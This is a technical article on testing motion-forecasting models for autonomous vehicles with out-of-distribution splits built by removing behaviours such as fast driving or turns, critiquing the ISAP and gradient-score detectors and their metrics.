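# Out-of-distribution tests for motion forecasting made by removing behaviour patterns from the data

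## How forecasting models are tested on behaviour they were not trained on

Motion forecasting, or trajectory prediction, is the task of predicting where vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians will be over the next few seconds. A self-driving car needs these forecasts to plan its path. Most current forecasting models are neural networks that learn from recorded traffic. Good accuracy on more traffic of the same kind is weak evidence that a model will cope with behaviour missing from the recordings. In their survey *Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy*, Wang, Lavoie and colleagues (2025) point out that every dataset is finite and that a deployed system will inevitably meet behaviour outside it.

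Researchers can test a model on unfamiliar behaviour by removing one kind of behaviour, such as right turns or fast driving, from the training part of a large dataset. They train the model on the remaining training data and test it on cases of the kind they removed. This division of the dataset is called a constructed split, and the removed behaviour is the held-out pattern. Cases like the training data are in-distribution (ID), and cases unlike it are out-of-distribution (OOD). In a constructed split, the removal rule determines these labels, so labelling takes almost no work, but a badly chosen rule will produce bad labels.

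### The forecasting task and its errors

*Argoverse* (Chang, Lambert and colleagues, 2019) provides 324,557 five-second scenes of traffic in Pittsburgh and Miami. Each scene has one focal agent, the road user whose future the model has to predict, and in this dataset it is always a vehicle. The model receives the focal agent's positions over the first two seconds, ten per second, as the observed past. It can also use the positions of other road users and a map of the lanes. It then predicts the focal agent's next 30 positions, which cover three seconds. Other datasets use different time windows. In the successor, *Argoverse 2* (2023), the model receives five seconds and predicts six.

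Chang and colleagues show a scene in which a car is just pulling away from a stop line. It is impossible to tell from the car's observed past whether it will turn right or go straight. A simple baseline, which looks up similar trajectories and maps them onto the lanes, predicted both possibilities, each at several speeds. A test that accepted only one future would penalise this sensible answer. Forecasting benchmarks therefore let a model submit K futures for each scene and score only the best one.

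The usual scores are distances in metres. Write y_t for the true position at step t, ŷ_t for the predicted one, and T for the number of predicted steps. The average displacement error (ADE) is the mean distance over all steps, and the final displacement error (FDE) is the distance at the last step:

ADE = (1/T) Σ ‖ŷ_t − y_t‖,  FDE = ‖ŷ_T − y_T‖.

Suppose the car at the stop line turns right and the model predicts only three steps, one per second. The model's right-turn future is off by 0.3, 0.6 and 1.2 metres, so its ADE is 0.7 and its FDE is 1.2. The straight-on future is off by 0.5, 4 and 9 metres, so its ADE is 4.5 and its FDE is 9. With K = 2, the benchmark keeps only the better future and records minADE = 0.7 and minFDE = 1.2.

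Allowing more guesses greatly reduces the measured error. The simplest nearest-neighbour model that Chang and colleagues tried had a minFDE of 7.88 metres with one guess and 3.29 metres with six. They also note a weakness of counting only the best guess: a model with one good future and four bad ones scores the same as a model with five good ones. *Argoverse* defines minADE as the ADE of the future with the smallest FDE, whereas other papers take the smallest ADE directly. For these reasons, errors in metres are hard to compare across papers, especially when the prediction horizons also differ.

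The choice of K matters particularly for held-out patterns. With K = 1, a model that has learned right turns well will still often predict "straight on" at the stop line and incur a large error. The error on right turns therefore reflects both failure to learn the pattern and the ordinary ambiguity of traffic. With K = 6, a competent model can cover both options, so a large remaining error is clearer evidence that the model was unable to produce the correct future.

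### Two tests that share a split

In ordinary evaluation, the training and test scenes contain the same kinds of behaviour. Chang and colleagues set aside separate parts of each city for testing, so the places are new to the model, but cars turn, queue and change lanes in both the training and test areas. A constructed split lets the researcher control how behaviour differs between the training and test scenes, and it supports two tests.

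One test compares the model's ADE and FDE on ID and OOD cases to measure how much worse its forecasts get. The other measures how well an OOD detector separates removed cases from kept ones. The detector gives each input an OOD score, which should be higher the less the input resembles the training data, so removed cases should score higher than kept ones. Itkina and Kochenderfer (2022), in *Interpretable Self-Aware Neural Networks for Robust Trajectory Prediction*, ran both tests on one split by speed. They used the rise in error to argue that their OOD cases were worth detecting, and then measured detection.

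A model can do well on one of these tests and badly on the other. If a car travels slightly faster than anything in the training data, a detector may flag it correctly while the forecast remains good, because the model can still extrapolate a straight path. If a car drives straight for the whole observed past and then turns right, and the training data contained no right turns, the forecast will be far off, but the observed past contains nothing unusual for the detector to flag.

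A detector that has to warn in advance can use only the observed past, the map and the other agents. De Vita, Wiederer and Belagiannis (2026) impose this restriction on their score in *Forecasting the Past*. Guo and Su (2025), in *Adaptive Multi-Modal Out-of-Distribution Detection for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Vehicles*, instead monitor prediction errors and raise an alarm when the errors shift. Their detector can catch a late right turn, but only after part of the turn has happened, so they also measure detection delay. Results from the two kinds of detector therefore measure different things, even on the same split.

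### Why researchers build the novelty themselves

Testing on real unexpected events would be better, but they are hard to find. *Robustness in trajectory prediction for autonomous vehicles*, a survey by Hagenus, Mathiesen and colleagues (2024), calls this the "Curse of Rarity". Driving data contain so little about rare events that collecting enough of them takes an enormous increase in recording.

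Labelling is the other obstacle. *Argoverse 2* notes that forecasting data label themselves, since the car's actual path is known six seconds later. But someone still has to label which behaviour is novel, by defining novelty relative to a particular training set and then going through the recordings. Itkina and Kochenderfer add that nobody can foresee every scenario on the road, and conclude that nobody can assemble an OOD dataset by hand for training a detector. This objection is weaker for testing, where a researcher can test one well-defined kind of novelty and acknowledge that it is only one.

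Hagenus and colleagues distinguish tests on slices, which are chosen subsets of real recordings, from tests on perturbed data, in which the researcher alters the inputs. Of the 17 papers in their survey, three tested on slices and most tested on perturbed data. Altered inputs are easy to produce in any quantity, but they may not be realistic. A third source of unfamiliar test cases is a recorded shift, a difference that comes from where, when or by whom the data were collected, as in the Shifts dataset with its unseen cities and weather. A constructed split uses a slice of real motion, as ordinary slicing does, but the researcher also removes that slice from the training data.

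### How to construct a split

The procedure runs as follows, with right turns as the example.

1. Choose a property that a program can compute for every trajectory. For right turns it could be the total signed bend of the path. Schmidt, Jordan and colleagues (2022), in *MEAT*, extract manoeuvres from the agent's dynamics together with the lane segments it travelled along, so that the map helps to decide what counts as a turn.
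2. Choose a threshold. A path that bends to the right by more than this amount counts as a right turn.
3. Remove every matching case from the training data, and also from any validation data that help to choose the final model.
4. Train a fresh model on what remains. A published model will not do, because it has already learned from right turns. Each held-out pattern needs its own training run.
5. Apply the same rule to the test scenes, which played no part in training. Compare errors and OOD scores between the kept cases and the removed kind.

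The threshold in step 2 can separate nearly identical cases, because speed and curvature are continuous. If the limit is 10 metres of travel, a car that covered 9.9 metres is labelled familiar and one that covered 10.1 metres is labelled novel, though no sensible detector would treat them differently. The researcher can leave a gap between the two groups, but must then discard the cases inside it. Without a gap, a detector loses points for failing to separate borderline cases that barely differ.

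Three further decisions affect what the results mean.

The property that decides which cases are OOD can be computed from different parts of the trajectory. Itkina and Kochenderfer use only the observed past, so whatever makes a case OOD is present in the model's input. De Vita and colleagues remove turns from Argoverse using a sum over the points of the trajectory, and in their notation those points include the future. A car can therefore count as turning right because of something it does after the model has made its forecast. This is fair when testing forecasts, since the model's job is to predict the future correctly. But when testing OOD detection, some OOD cases may show no sign of being OOD in the input. The problem is more severe if the property is computed from the future alone.

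A rule for removing a behaviour pattern can apply to the focal agent only or to every agent in the scene. An average Argoverse scene contains 50 tracked objects, so if the researcher removes only the scenes in which the focal agent turns right, other cars in the training data still turn right. The model then receives right turns as context, and if its training objective also covers the surrounding agents, it learns to predict them too. The held-out pattern is therefore rare only among focal agents. Removing every scene that contains a right turn avoids this problem but can discard much of the data. For example, if 2% of tracks were right turns and they occurred independently of each other, the probability that a scene with 50 tracks had none would be 0.98^50, or about 0.36, so the filter would discard nearly two thirds of the scenes.

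Removing a behaviour pattern also shrinks the training set. Both changes tend to raise error, and the split by itself cannot separate their effects. The amount of data lost depends on the rule. *Efficient Motion Prediction* (2024) describes the Argoverse scenes as rather simple, with most vehicles going straight ahead, so a rule that catches only right turns should remove a minority of them. That minority should be larger than in ordinary traffic, because Chang and colleagues deliberately searched their recordings for turns and intersections. A speed limit at the median removes far more. De Vita and colleagues' Argoverse results varied a good deal between repeated runs, and they suspect that training failed to converge because they had removed "a large portion of trajectories". One way to separate the two effects is to train a second model on a random sample of the same reduced size. If its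 errors on right turns are just as large, the cause is the smaller training set rather than the missing pattern.

### Scoring a detector

The most common measure of detection is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (2018) describes it as the probability that an anomalous example gets a higher OOD score than an in-distribution one. Ties count as half. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1 (or 100%), and random scores give 0.5.

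The example table lists three OOD cases and four ID cases in order of OOD score. For each row, the last column gives the share of OOD cases among all cases down to that row, which is the precision of an alarm threshold set at that row's score.

| OOD score | True label | Precision so far |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | OOD | 1/1 |
| 0.7 | ID | 1/2 |
| 0.6 | OOD | 2/3 |
| 0.4 | ID | 2/4 |
| 0.3 | OOD | 3/5 |
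| 0.2 | ID | 3/6 |
| 0.1 | ID | 3/7 |

Pairing each of the three OOD cases with each of the four ID cases gives 12 pairs. The OOD score of 0.9 is higher than all four ID scores, 0.6 is higher than three of them, and 0.3 is higher than two. The OOD case therefore scores higher in nine of the 12 pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75.

Average precision is the mean of the precision values at the rows of the same ranking that hold a positive case. With OOD as the positive class, those values are 1, 2/3 and 3/5, and their mean is 0.76. Average precision estimates the area under the precision-recall curve. *Ensemble Distribution Distillation* (2019) states that a random detector's area under this curve equals the share of positive cases in the test set. Here that chance level is 3/7, or 0.43, rather than 0.5.

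The table can also be read from the bottom up, with ID as the positive class. The precisions at the four ID cases are then 1, 1, 3/4 and 2/3, so the average precision is 0.85, against a chance level of 0.57. The detector and its AUROC of 0.75 are unchanged. Because average precision depends on which class is positive, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, insist that anyone who reports it must also name the positive class.

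Comparing average precision across papers can mislead, because the score expected by chance equals the share of test cases counted as positive. The experiments in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* have one OOD case for every five ID cases and count OOD as positive, so chance is 1/6, or about 0.17. Itkina and Kochenderfer count ID as positive, and their speed split has 7,270 ID and 3,267 OOD test cases, so chance is 7,270/10,537, or about 0.69. An average precision of 0.7 would therefore be well above chance in the first setting but barely above it in the second.

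AUROC avoids this dependence, but it doesn't show how often an alarm is false, which would matter to a user on the road. If each ID case in the table is replaced with ten copies, the AUROC remains 0.75 because the proportion of correctly ranked pairs is unchanged. The average precision for OOD falls from 0.76 to 0.43, because every alarm threshold below the top score now produces many more false alarms. Novel cases are much rarer in real driving than in a constructed test set, so a detector with a good AUROC on such a set can still raise mostly false alarms on the road.

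### The ceiling on AUROC

Some held-out patterns limit what any detector can achieve. Let q be the share of OOD test cases whose inputs are indistinguishable from ID inputs, in the sense that the two follow the same distribution. Draw one OOD case and one ID case at random. With probability 1 − q the OOD case has something unusual in its input, and the best conceivable detector always ranks it higher. With probability q there is no difference to exploit. The two scores are then two draws from one distribution, and the OOD case comes out ahead half the time. So

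best possible AUROC = (1 − q) × 1 + q × ½ = 1 − q/2.

Suppose, for illustration, that 60% of the right-turning cars in the test set begin to turn after the observed past ends, and that until then they are indistinguishable from the kept traffic. Then q = 0.6 and the AUROC ceiling is 0.70. A detector that scores 0.70 on this split is doing as well as possible, though the same score would look mediocre elsewhere. If a detector scores 0.65, the hidden turns contribute 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 of that. The visible turns contribute the other 0.35 out of a possible 0.40, which is an AUROC of 0.875 on the cases where detection was possible.

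The derivation holds only if "indistinguishable" is meant strictly. Cars that are about to turn right do not resemble a random sample of traffic, because they are near junctions and many are slowing down. If the hidden turns look like only the quarter of ID inputs that come from junctions, a detector that gave every junction input a raised score would rank the hidden turns above the other three quarters of the ID cases and tie them with the rest. The ceiling would then rise to 1 − (0.6 × 0.25)/2, about 0.93, but the detector would be flagging all cars at junctions, including those that go straight on. A detector can therefore achieve a result above 1 − q/2 in practice, but it is then necessary to check what the detector has picked up.

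The value of q depends on the input as well as on the pattern. A longer observed past will include the start of more turns. The map can reveal a turn even while the car is still driving straight, because a car in a lane that leads only to the right is an unusual input for a model trained without right turns. When the removal rule uses only the observed past, q is zero and the ceiling is 1. An OOD score can reach this ceiling without any knowledge of the forecasting model, because the quantity in the removal rule, used directly as the score, separates the two groups without error.

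## Leaving fast vehicles out of nuScenes

Itkina and Kochenderfer built their speed split, an early example of a constructed split, with a rule of this kind, which uses only the observed past. Itkina (2022) gave preliminary results on it in *Uncertainty-Aware Spatiotemporal Perception for Autonomous Vehicles*, the slides of a thesis defence that February. The paper appeared at the Conference on Robot Learning later that year and added a second split, based on the map. The forecasting model used with both splits dates from 2019. The speed split is fairly old by the field's standards, but it is still worth examining because its rule is simple enough that we can see what a high detection score on it means.

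### The speed rule

The nuScenes dataset contains 1,000 driving scenes from Boston and Singapore. Each lasts 20 seconds, with positions annotated by hand twice a second. A test case is one vehicle at one moment, so the same vehicle can supply several cases. The model receives one second of past observations and predicts the next six seconds.

Itkina and Kochenderfer measure the straight-line distance between the oldest and newest observed positions. Cases under 10 metres are in-distribution (ID), and the rest are out-of-distribution (OOD). Ten metres in one second is 36 km/h, an ordinary speed on a city street, so the fast vehicles are unfamiliar only relative to this training set. The split has 25,669 ID training cases, 7,270 ID test cases and 3,267 OOD test cases.

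The rule leaves some fast driving in the training data. It applies only to the focal agent, so the vehicles around it can be fast. It is also based only on the observed second, so a car that covers 9 metres in that second and then accelerates to 50 km/h stays in the training data, and the model learns to predict its fast future. There is also no gap between the two groups, since the number of vehicles peaks at 0 metres and again at about 5, then declines gradually past the threshold.

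The data follow the public nuScenes split from *CoverNet* (Phan-Minh, Grigore and colleagues, 2019), which has 9,041 test cases, but the speed split has 10,537. Some of its test cases must therefore come from the public training or tuning data, and these are most likely the fast vehicles that the rule removed from that data. If so, the model has already trained on slower vehicles from the same scenes, and these test cases differ little from its training data except in speed.

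### How ISAP computes an OOD score

The detector is called ISAP, for Interpretable Self-Aware Prediction. It builds on CoverNet, a forecasting model by Phan-Minh and colleagues that chooses a trajectory from a fixed list instead of calculating positions freely. To make the list, they sampled 20,000 trajectories from the training data. They then repeatedly picked the trajectory that was close to the most trajectories not yet covered, until every sampled trajectory was within a chosen distance of one they had picked. With a distance of 8 metres, 64 trajectories were enough for nuScenes, and ISAP uses a list of this size.

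CoverNet takes as input a picture of the scene from above, showing the road, the focal agent's past and the other agents, along with the focal agent's speed, acceleration and rate of turning as numbers. It outputs a probability for each candidate trajectory. These probabilities sum to one even if the input resembles nothing in the training data, so CoverNet could give a trajectory a probability of 0.9 whether the training data contained thousands of similar cases or none.

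ISAP also measures how much training data supports the answer, using a method from *Posterior Network* (Charpentier, Zügner and Günnemann, 2020). With a single latent space, the method works as follows.

1. An encoder turns the input into a short vector z, a point in the latent space.
2. For each candidate c, a normalizing flow estimates the density r(z|c), which is high if training cases with that answer lie close to z. A normalizing flow reshapes a simple probability distribution into a complicated one through a series of reversible steps, so that the total probability stays at one.
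3. The density is multiplied by N_c, the weight of candidate c in the training data. This gives a pseudo-count, as if the model had seen that many similar cases with that answer. Adding one gives α_c = 1 + N_c · r(z|c).
4. The forecast probability of candidate c is α_c/α_0, where α_0 is the sum of all the α values. This sum is the evidence, and low evidence means a high OOD score.

The α values are the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution, which is a distribution over sets of probabilities. It concentrates more tightly around one set as the evidence increases.

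For example, three candidates might have N = 60, 30 and 10, and densities of 2, 0.5 and 0.1 at a familiar point. Their α values are then 121, 16 and 2, the evidence is 139, and the leading candidate has a probability of 0.87. At an unfamiliar point where all three densities are 0.01, the α values are 1.6, 1.3 and 1.1, the evidence falls to 4, and the leading candidate's probability falls to 0.40. With 64 candidates and no support for any of them, the evidence would be 64.

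Charpentier and colleagues argue that this works without any OOD training data because the total is fixed, so high density around the training cases leaves little for the rest of the space. They set N_c to the number of training cases in each class, whereas Itkina and Kochenderfer chose the sum of the N_c by trial.

ISAP's own addition is to divide the latent space into three four-number vectors, one each for the agent's past behaviour, the map and the social context, meaning the surrounding agents. Each vector has its own 64 normalizing flows and a decoder that reconstructs the matching part of the input. During training, the reconstruction errors push each branch to keep the information relevant to its part. ISAP then averages the three sets of α values. The division is meant to let an engineer see whether an alarm comes from strange driving, a strange road or strange traffic.

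### The detection results

Itkina and Kochenderfer compared ISAP with plain CoverNet, ensembles of five and ten CoverNet models, and a version of ISAP with a single latent vector. They tried two kinds of score for detecting out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs. The first treats an input as more likely to be OOD when the most probable candidate has a low probability. The second does so when evidence is low or, for an ensemble, when its members disagree about that probability. Average precision is computed with in-distribution (ID) inputs as the positive class.

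| Method | AUROC, leading probability | AUROC, evidence or disagreement | Average precision, evidence or disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoverNet | 0.241 | – | – |
| Ensemble of five | 0.218 | 0.693 | 0.810 |
| Ensemble of ten | 0.240 | 0.913 | 0.961 |
| ISAP, single latent vector | 0.652 | 0.919 | 0.960 |
| ISAP | 0.871 | 0.955 | 0.976 |

CoverNet's AUROC of 0.241 is far below the chance level of 0.5. Given a random slow vehicle and a random fast one, CoverNet is more confident about the fast one about 76% of the time. If high confidence were used to flag out-of-distribution cases instead, the AUROC would be 0.759, higher than that of the disagreement among five models. But nobody would know to reverse the score without having seen the fast cases.

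CoverNet's Brier scores suggest that its high confidence about fast vehicles was not justified by their futures being easier to predict. The Brier score here is the average distance between the predicted probabilities and the correct answer, so lower is better. CoverNet scored 0.837 on slow vehicles and 1.011 on fast ones. Giving all 64 candidates the same probability would score 0.992, slightly better than CoverNet did on fast vehicles. Charpentier and colleagues saw something similar in image classification, where an earlier Dirichlet method became more confident on inputs far from its training data. CoverNet receives speed as a plain number, and a number above the training range may push its outputs towards certainty in the same way, though the experiment does not isolate this cause.

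Chance average precision on this split is 0.69, so the precision figures look better than they are. The ensemble of five, at 0.810, covers only 39% of the distance from chance to a perfect score, while the ensemble of ten covers 87% and ISAP 92%. CoverNet's average precision, based on its highest probability, was 0.542, well below chance.

I would not read much into the smaller gaps.

The results table gives one value per method, with no repeated runs, so single-latent ISAP (0.919) and the ensemble of ten (0.913) could easily swap places with new random seeds. The jump from five models to ten is large, given that the extra models only improve the estimate of the same disagreement, and another set of five might have scored quite differently.

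Itkina and Kochenderfer suggest that ISAP beats its single-latent version because simpler, interpretable latent vectors make uncertainty easier to estimate. But ISAP also has a smaller image network and the extra reconstruction task, and it was trained for a fixed 25 epochs, whereas each of the other models is the version that did best on validation data. ISAP's forecasts on slow vehicles were slightly worse than CoverNet's, with a single-guess minADE of 4.711 metres against 4.327. ISAP needs only one network pass, but it ran at 0.80 forecasts per second, slower than the ensemble of five at 0.92 and faster than the ensemble of ten at 0.46.

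### A rule that needs no network

The removal rule uses a distance computed by a single subtraction on the input. When this distance is used directly as the OOD score, its AUROC on this split is exactly 1, higher than that of any network in the table.

This comparison favours the distance rule in one respect, because whoever writes the rule knows which behaviour is missing from the training data, and ISAP doesn't use that knowledge. A fairer comparison would be with a range check, which records the smallest and largest training values of a few simple quantities, such as distance covered, speed, acceleration and rate of turning, and flags any new case that falls outside them. An engineer could write this check without seeing any OOD data. On this split, the check on distance would flag practically every fast vehicle and almost no slow ones, though the checks on other quantities would add some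 false alarms. Itkina and Kochenderfer compared ISAP only with other neural networks, so their results don't show whether it adds anything to such a check.

ISAP is also well placed to detect speed. All three of its branches receive speed as an input, and the agent decoder has to reconstruct both the past positions and the speed from a four-number vector. That vector can hardly leave speed out, so a density over it will behave much like a density over speed. When Itkina and Kochenderfer plotted the agent branch's evidence against distance covered, the evidence followed the number of training cases at each distance and fell for fast vehicles, as it should. The split therefore tests ISAP on a quantity that its design preserves.

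Itkina's thesis slides give evidence values for one slow and one fast vehicle. The agent branch had 22,479 for the slow vehicle and 67 for the fast one, barely above the minimum of 64. The social-context values were close, at 4,004 and 4,270, and both map values were below 160. Since ISAP averages the branches, almost all of the difference between these two vehicles came from the agent branch.

Across the test set, the map branch's evidence was also lower for fast vehicles. Itkina and Kochenderfer suggest this is because fast vehicles tend to be on different kinds of road, such as multi-lane highways. That is plausible, but the map branch also receives the vehicle's speed, so its evidence could be lower even on a familiar road. The split therefore cannot show that ISAP attributes its uncertainty to the right source.

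The test is still useful because some methods fail even on this easy split. CoverNet and both ensembles also had the speed in their input, yet they were more confident on the fast vehicles left out of training. Passing the test shows only that a detector meets a basic requirement.

### What the rise in error shows

Itkina and Kochenderfer measured CoverNet's errors on slow and fast vehicles to support the choice of split. The minADE for a single prediction rose from 4.327 metres on slow vehicles to 7.130 metres on fast ones, and the FDE rose from 9.474 to 13.632 metres.

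Faster vehicles also cover more ground, which alone raises errors in metres. Suppose a model underestimates every vehicle's speed by 10% and gets everything else right. After six seconds it is off by 3 metres for a vehicle at 5 m/s and by 7.2 metres for one at 12 m/s. Its ADE is 2.4 times as large for the faster vehicle, even if both speeds are familiar to the model. CoverNet's ADE rose by a factor of only 1.65. The paper does not give each group's average speed, but many vehicles in the slow group were stopped or moving at about 5 m/s, so a speed difference like the one in this example is realistic.

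A rough comparison with the original CoverNet also suggests that removing fast vehicles from training barely changed the overall error. Phan-Minh and colleagues trained the original on all speeds, and with 64 candidates it had a minADE of 5.16 metres for a single guess and an FDE of 10.84. For the CoverNet trained without fast vehicles, averaging the slow and fast errors, weighted by their numbers of test cases, gives 5.20 and 10.76. The two test sets differ, and Itkina and Kochenderfer dropped vehicles with less than a second of observed past, which could make their cases easier. The public test set probably has a smaller share of fast vehicles, but using a smaller share would bring the weighted average below 5.20 and make the removal look even less harmful.

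The list of candidate trajectories may help explain this. *CoverNet* draws its fixed list from the training data, and *Motion Prediction using Trajectory Sets and Self-Driving Domain Knowledge* (2020) describes computing the nuScenes lists from all training trajectories. SISL's code for ISAP, *Interpretable Self-Aware Prediction (ISAP)* (2022), uses ready-made CoverNet lists. The model could therefore probably still choose fast futures, and slow vehicles that sped up gave it some training examples of them.

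CoverNet with 64 candidates is also a weak model for validating a split. In Phan-Minh and colleagues' results, its ADE was 5.16 metres, compared with 4.61 metres for a forecast that continued at the current speed and heading. That simpler forecast would have been a useful check here because it is not trained on data, so any rise in its error between slow and fast vehicles must have a cause other than missing training cases. A control model trained on all speeds would measure the effect of the removal directly.

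### The map split

For their second split, Itkina and Kochenderfer took the ID cases from two Singapore neighbourhoods, Holland Village and Queenstown, excluding scenes whose descriptions mention "roundabout" or "big street". The OOD cases come from Boston scenes whose descriptions mention "roundabout". This leaves 8,110 ID cases for training, 2,186 ID cases for testing and only 364 OOD cases for testing. CoverNet's minADE for a single guess rose from 4.732 to 6.111 metres.

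The 364 OOD cases are not all independent, because cases from the same scene share a road and often a vehicle. The public split has nearly 50,000 cases from at most 1,000 scenes, or about 50 per scene. At that rate, the OOD cases would come from about seven scenes, so a detector that did badly on one roundabout could lose a good part of its score.

| Method | AUROC, leading probability | AUROC, evidence or disagreement |
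|---|---|---|
| CoverNet | 0.690 | – |
| Ensemble of five | 0.786 | 0.552 |
| Ensemble of ten | 0.777 | 0.553 |
| ISAP, single latent vector | 0.724 | 0.756 |
| ISAP | 0.806 | 0.838 |

Disagreement within the ensemble of ten scores 0.553, barely better than chance and far behind ISAP's 0.838. But the ensemble's ordinary confidence, which was worse than chance on the speed split, detects the Boston cases fairly well. The best ensemble score in the table is 0.786, about 0.05 below ISAP. For average precision, the chance level here is 0.857. ISAP is well above it at 0.968, while disagreement within the ensemble of ten is barely above it at 0.875.

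Itkina and Kochenderfer attribute the lower scores on this split partly to its labels. The descriptions refer to whole scenes, so a vehicle can be on a straight road in a scene with a roundabout elsewhere. They say that most but not all OOD cases contain a roundabout, and that a few larger roads may remain in the ID data. If 32% of the OOD cases were indistinguishable from ID cases, the highest possible AUROC would be 0.84, about what ISAP scores.

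Probably fewer are indistinguishable, because the two cities drive on opposite sides of the road. A vehicle on a straight Boston road keeps to the right, which no vehicle in the training data should do. Such a case is mislabelled if the held-out pattern is roundabouts, but not if it is Boston traffic. The split changes the city, the driving side and the type of junction together, so a detector could score well by recognising any of them. Itkina and Kochenderfer show a roundabout where the map branch's evidence is much lower than on a straight Singapore road, and they attribute the drop to the unfamiliar junction. The driving side would explain it equally well. Testing on roundabouts in Singapore, or on ordinary Boston streets, would have separated the two explanations.

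### Later tests on nuScenes

Neither split seems to have become a shared benchmark. SISL published the code with instructions that list scripts only for the speed experiment, so anyone who wanted the map split would have to rebuild it from the paper's description.

Later papers define their own shifts on nuScenes. *Uncertainty-Aware Trajectory Prediction via Rule-Regularized Heteroscedastic Deep Classification* (2025) uses the shift most similar to the map split. It trains on one city and tests on the other without using roundabouts to select scenes, so it doesn't isolate a type of junction, but it can use far more of the data. *Safe, Out-of-Distribution-Adaptive MPC with Conformalized Neural Network Ensembles* (2024) tests detection on pedestrians, with 6,230 normal trajectories and 230 in which the behaviour is shifted. Its ensemble-based detector flagged 211 of the 230, but a detection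 rate at one alarm threshold cannot be compared with ISAP's AUROC.

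## Leaving turns and high speeds out of Argoverse

De Vita and colleagues made three splits from the first Argoverse dataset. One leaves out right turns, another leaves out left turns, and the third leaves out vehicles with a high maximum speed. Because the dataset and the forecasting model stay the same, the splits should show how a detector's performance varies with the kind of behaviour left out. But the rules that define the splits make the results hard to interpret. The turn rule depends on speed as well as turning, and as printed it would also remove nearly all straight driving.

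The forecasting model is the Hierarchical Vector Transformer, which Zhou, Ye and colleagues describe in *HiVT*. It forecasts every agent in a scene in one pass. It represents each agent's past as the steps between its successive positions, and rotates the agent's surroundings to match its heading, so a right turn looks the same whether the car starts out facing north or east. The network combines information about each agent, its nearby lanes and its neighbours, passes information between agents further apart, and produces six possible futures for each agent.

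De Vita and colleagues trained a separate HiVT for each split and tested each one on the full Argoverse validation set of 39,472 scenes.

### A detector that forecasts the past

De Vita and colleagues need to compute their score before the future is known, so they have a second decoder forecast part of the observed past.

1. Train HiVT in the usual way, then freeze its encoder. The original forecasts stay exactly as they were.
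2. Split the two-second observed past into halves of ten positions each.
3. Stretch the first half to 20 positions by linear interpolation, because the encoder expects 20. Stretch the second half to 30, the length of a normal forecast.
4. Train a new decoder to predict the second half from the encoder's output for the first half. It predicts a mixture of Gaussian distributions, so each predicted position comes with a spread, and its loss is the negative log-likelihood of the true positions.
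5. For a test case, compute this loss and its gradient with respect to the numbers entering the decoder's last layer. The length of that gradient (its L2 norm) is the OOD score.

The gradient measures how much the loss would change if those numbers changed slightly. The simplest case is a single Gaussian in one dimension. If the prediction misses by e metres and has a standard deviation of σ, the loss is e²/(2σ²) + ln σ plus a constant, and its slope with respect to the predicted position is e/σ². The example below uses made-up errors.

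| Case | Error e | Spread σ | Loss, without the constant | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 0.5 m | 0.5 m | −0.19 | 2 |
| Unfamiliar, decoder confident | 2 m | 0.5 m | 7.31 | 8 |
| Unfamiliar, decoder unsure | 2 m | 2 m | 1.19 | 0.5 |

The real score also includes slopes for the spreads and mixture weights, but the pattern matters for the results below. A wrong prediction with a narrow spread produces a large gradient. If the decoder predicts a wider spread on an unfamiliar case, the gradient can be smaller than on familiar cases, even though the error and the loss are larger.

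The stretching in step 3 also makes vehicles appear slower. Ten positions have nine steps between them and 20 have 19, so each stretched step is 9/19 as long as the real one. HiVT receives the steps without their durations, so every vehicle appears to move at about 47% of its real speed. In the speed split, when a car travels at 1.5 times the limit, the encoder's input corresponds to about 0.7 times the limit, which is within the encoder's training range. The new decoder's predictions can still go wrong, because it was trained only on slow vehicles that had been slowed down further.

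### Results on the three splits

De Vita and colleagues compared their score with three standard detectors fitted to HiVT's latent space. Kernel density estimation (KDE) places a small bump of probability on every training point and flags cases where the total probability is low. A one-class support vector machine (SVM) draws a boundary around the training points. An isolation forest cuts the space at random and flags cases that a few cuts separate from the rest. The table gives AUROC, where random guessing scores 50%.

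| Held-out pattern | KDE | One-class SVM | Isolation forest | Gradient score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right turns | 56.1% | 56.4% | 61.0% | 71.3% |
| Left turns | 55.2% | 52.8% | 53.2% | 70.3% |
| High maximum speed | 70.8% | 61.6% | 65.4% | 79.2% |

The gradient score leads these three methods by 8 to 15 percentage points, which is a large margin, but over a limited set of methods. De Vita and colleagues did not test an ensemble, an autoencoder or a simple check on the range of speeds or heading changes on Argoverse. They also did not report their own decoder's loss as a score there. They compared the gradient with the loss only on the Shifts dataset, where the gradient did much better, so the Argoverse results don't show whether the gain comes from the gradient or from the extra forecasting task.

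They also report no ADE or FDE for the three HiVT models, so we can't tell how much the missing behaviour harmed the forecasts. Those errors would have needed a careful baseline, since turns are hard even for models trained on them. Schmidt and colleagues tested the forecasting model LaneGCN, trained on all of Argoverse. With six guesses, its minFDE was 0.92 metres for straight driving, 1.42 for left turns and 1.60 for right turns.

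A test that leaves out high speeds would be easier to interpret. In the same tests, LaneGCN's minFDE was 1.02 metres for vehicles averaging under 4 m/s and 1.12 metres for those between 16 and 20 m/s, with a low of 0.95 metres in the 8–12 m/s range. A model trained on fast vehicles predicts them about as well as slow ones when it makes six predictions over a three-second horizon. If a HiVT model trained without fast vehicles did much worse on them, the missing training data would be a likely cause. De Vita and colleagues had the models needed for this comparison.

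### Detecting collisions in a simulator

De Vita and colleagues also tried the detector in Highway, a simple driving simulator, where it had to detect drives that end in a collision. They used reinforcement learning to train separate driving policies for merging, crossing an intersection and using a roundabout. Each policy produced 10,000 collision-free drives for training the detector, which learned to forecast the last five observed time steps. The test set for each task had 1,000 safe drives and 1,000 that ended in a collision. For the collision drives, they took the score one second before impact.

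| Task | Autoencoder | Masked autoencoder | Isolation forest | Gradient score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merge | 99.9% | 99.9% | 99.1% | 99.9% |
| Intersection | 64.3% | 65.5% | 67.9% | 96.1% |
| Roundabout | 85.1% | 85.8% | 91.1% | 95.8% |

An autoencoder compresses its input and then reconstructs it, so a large reconstruction error suggests an unfamiliar input. The masked version fills in missing time steps. Both match the gradient score on merging, which is evidently too easy a test to distinguish the methods. At the intersection, the gradient score is almost 30 points ahead, by far its largest lead in the paper.

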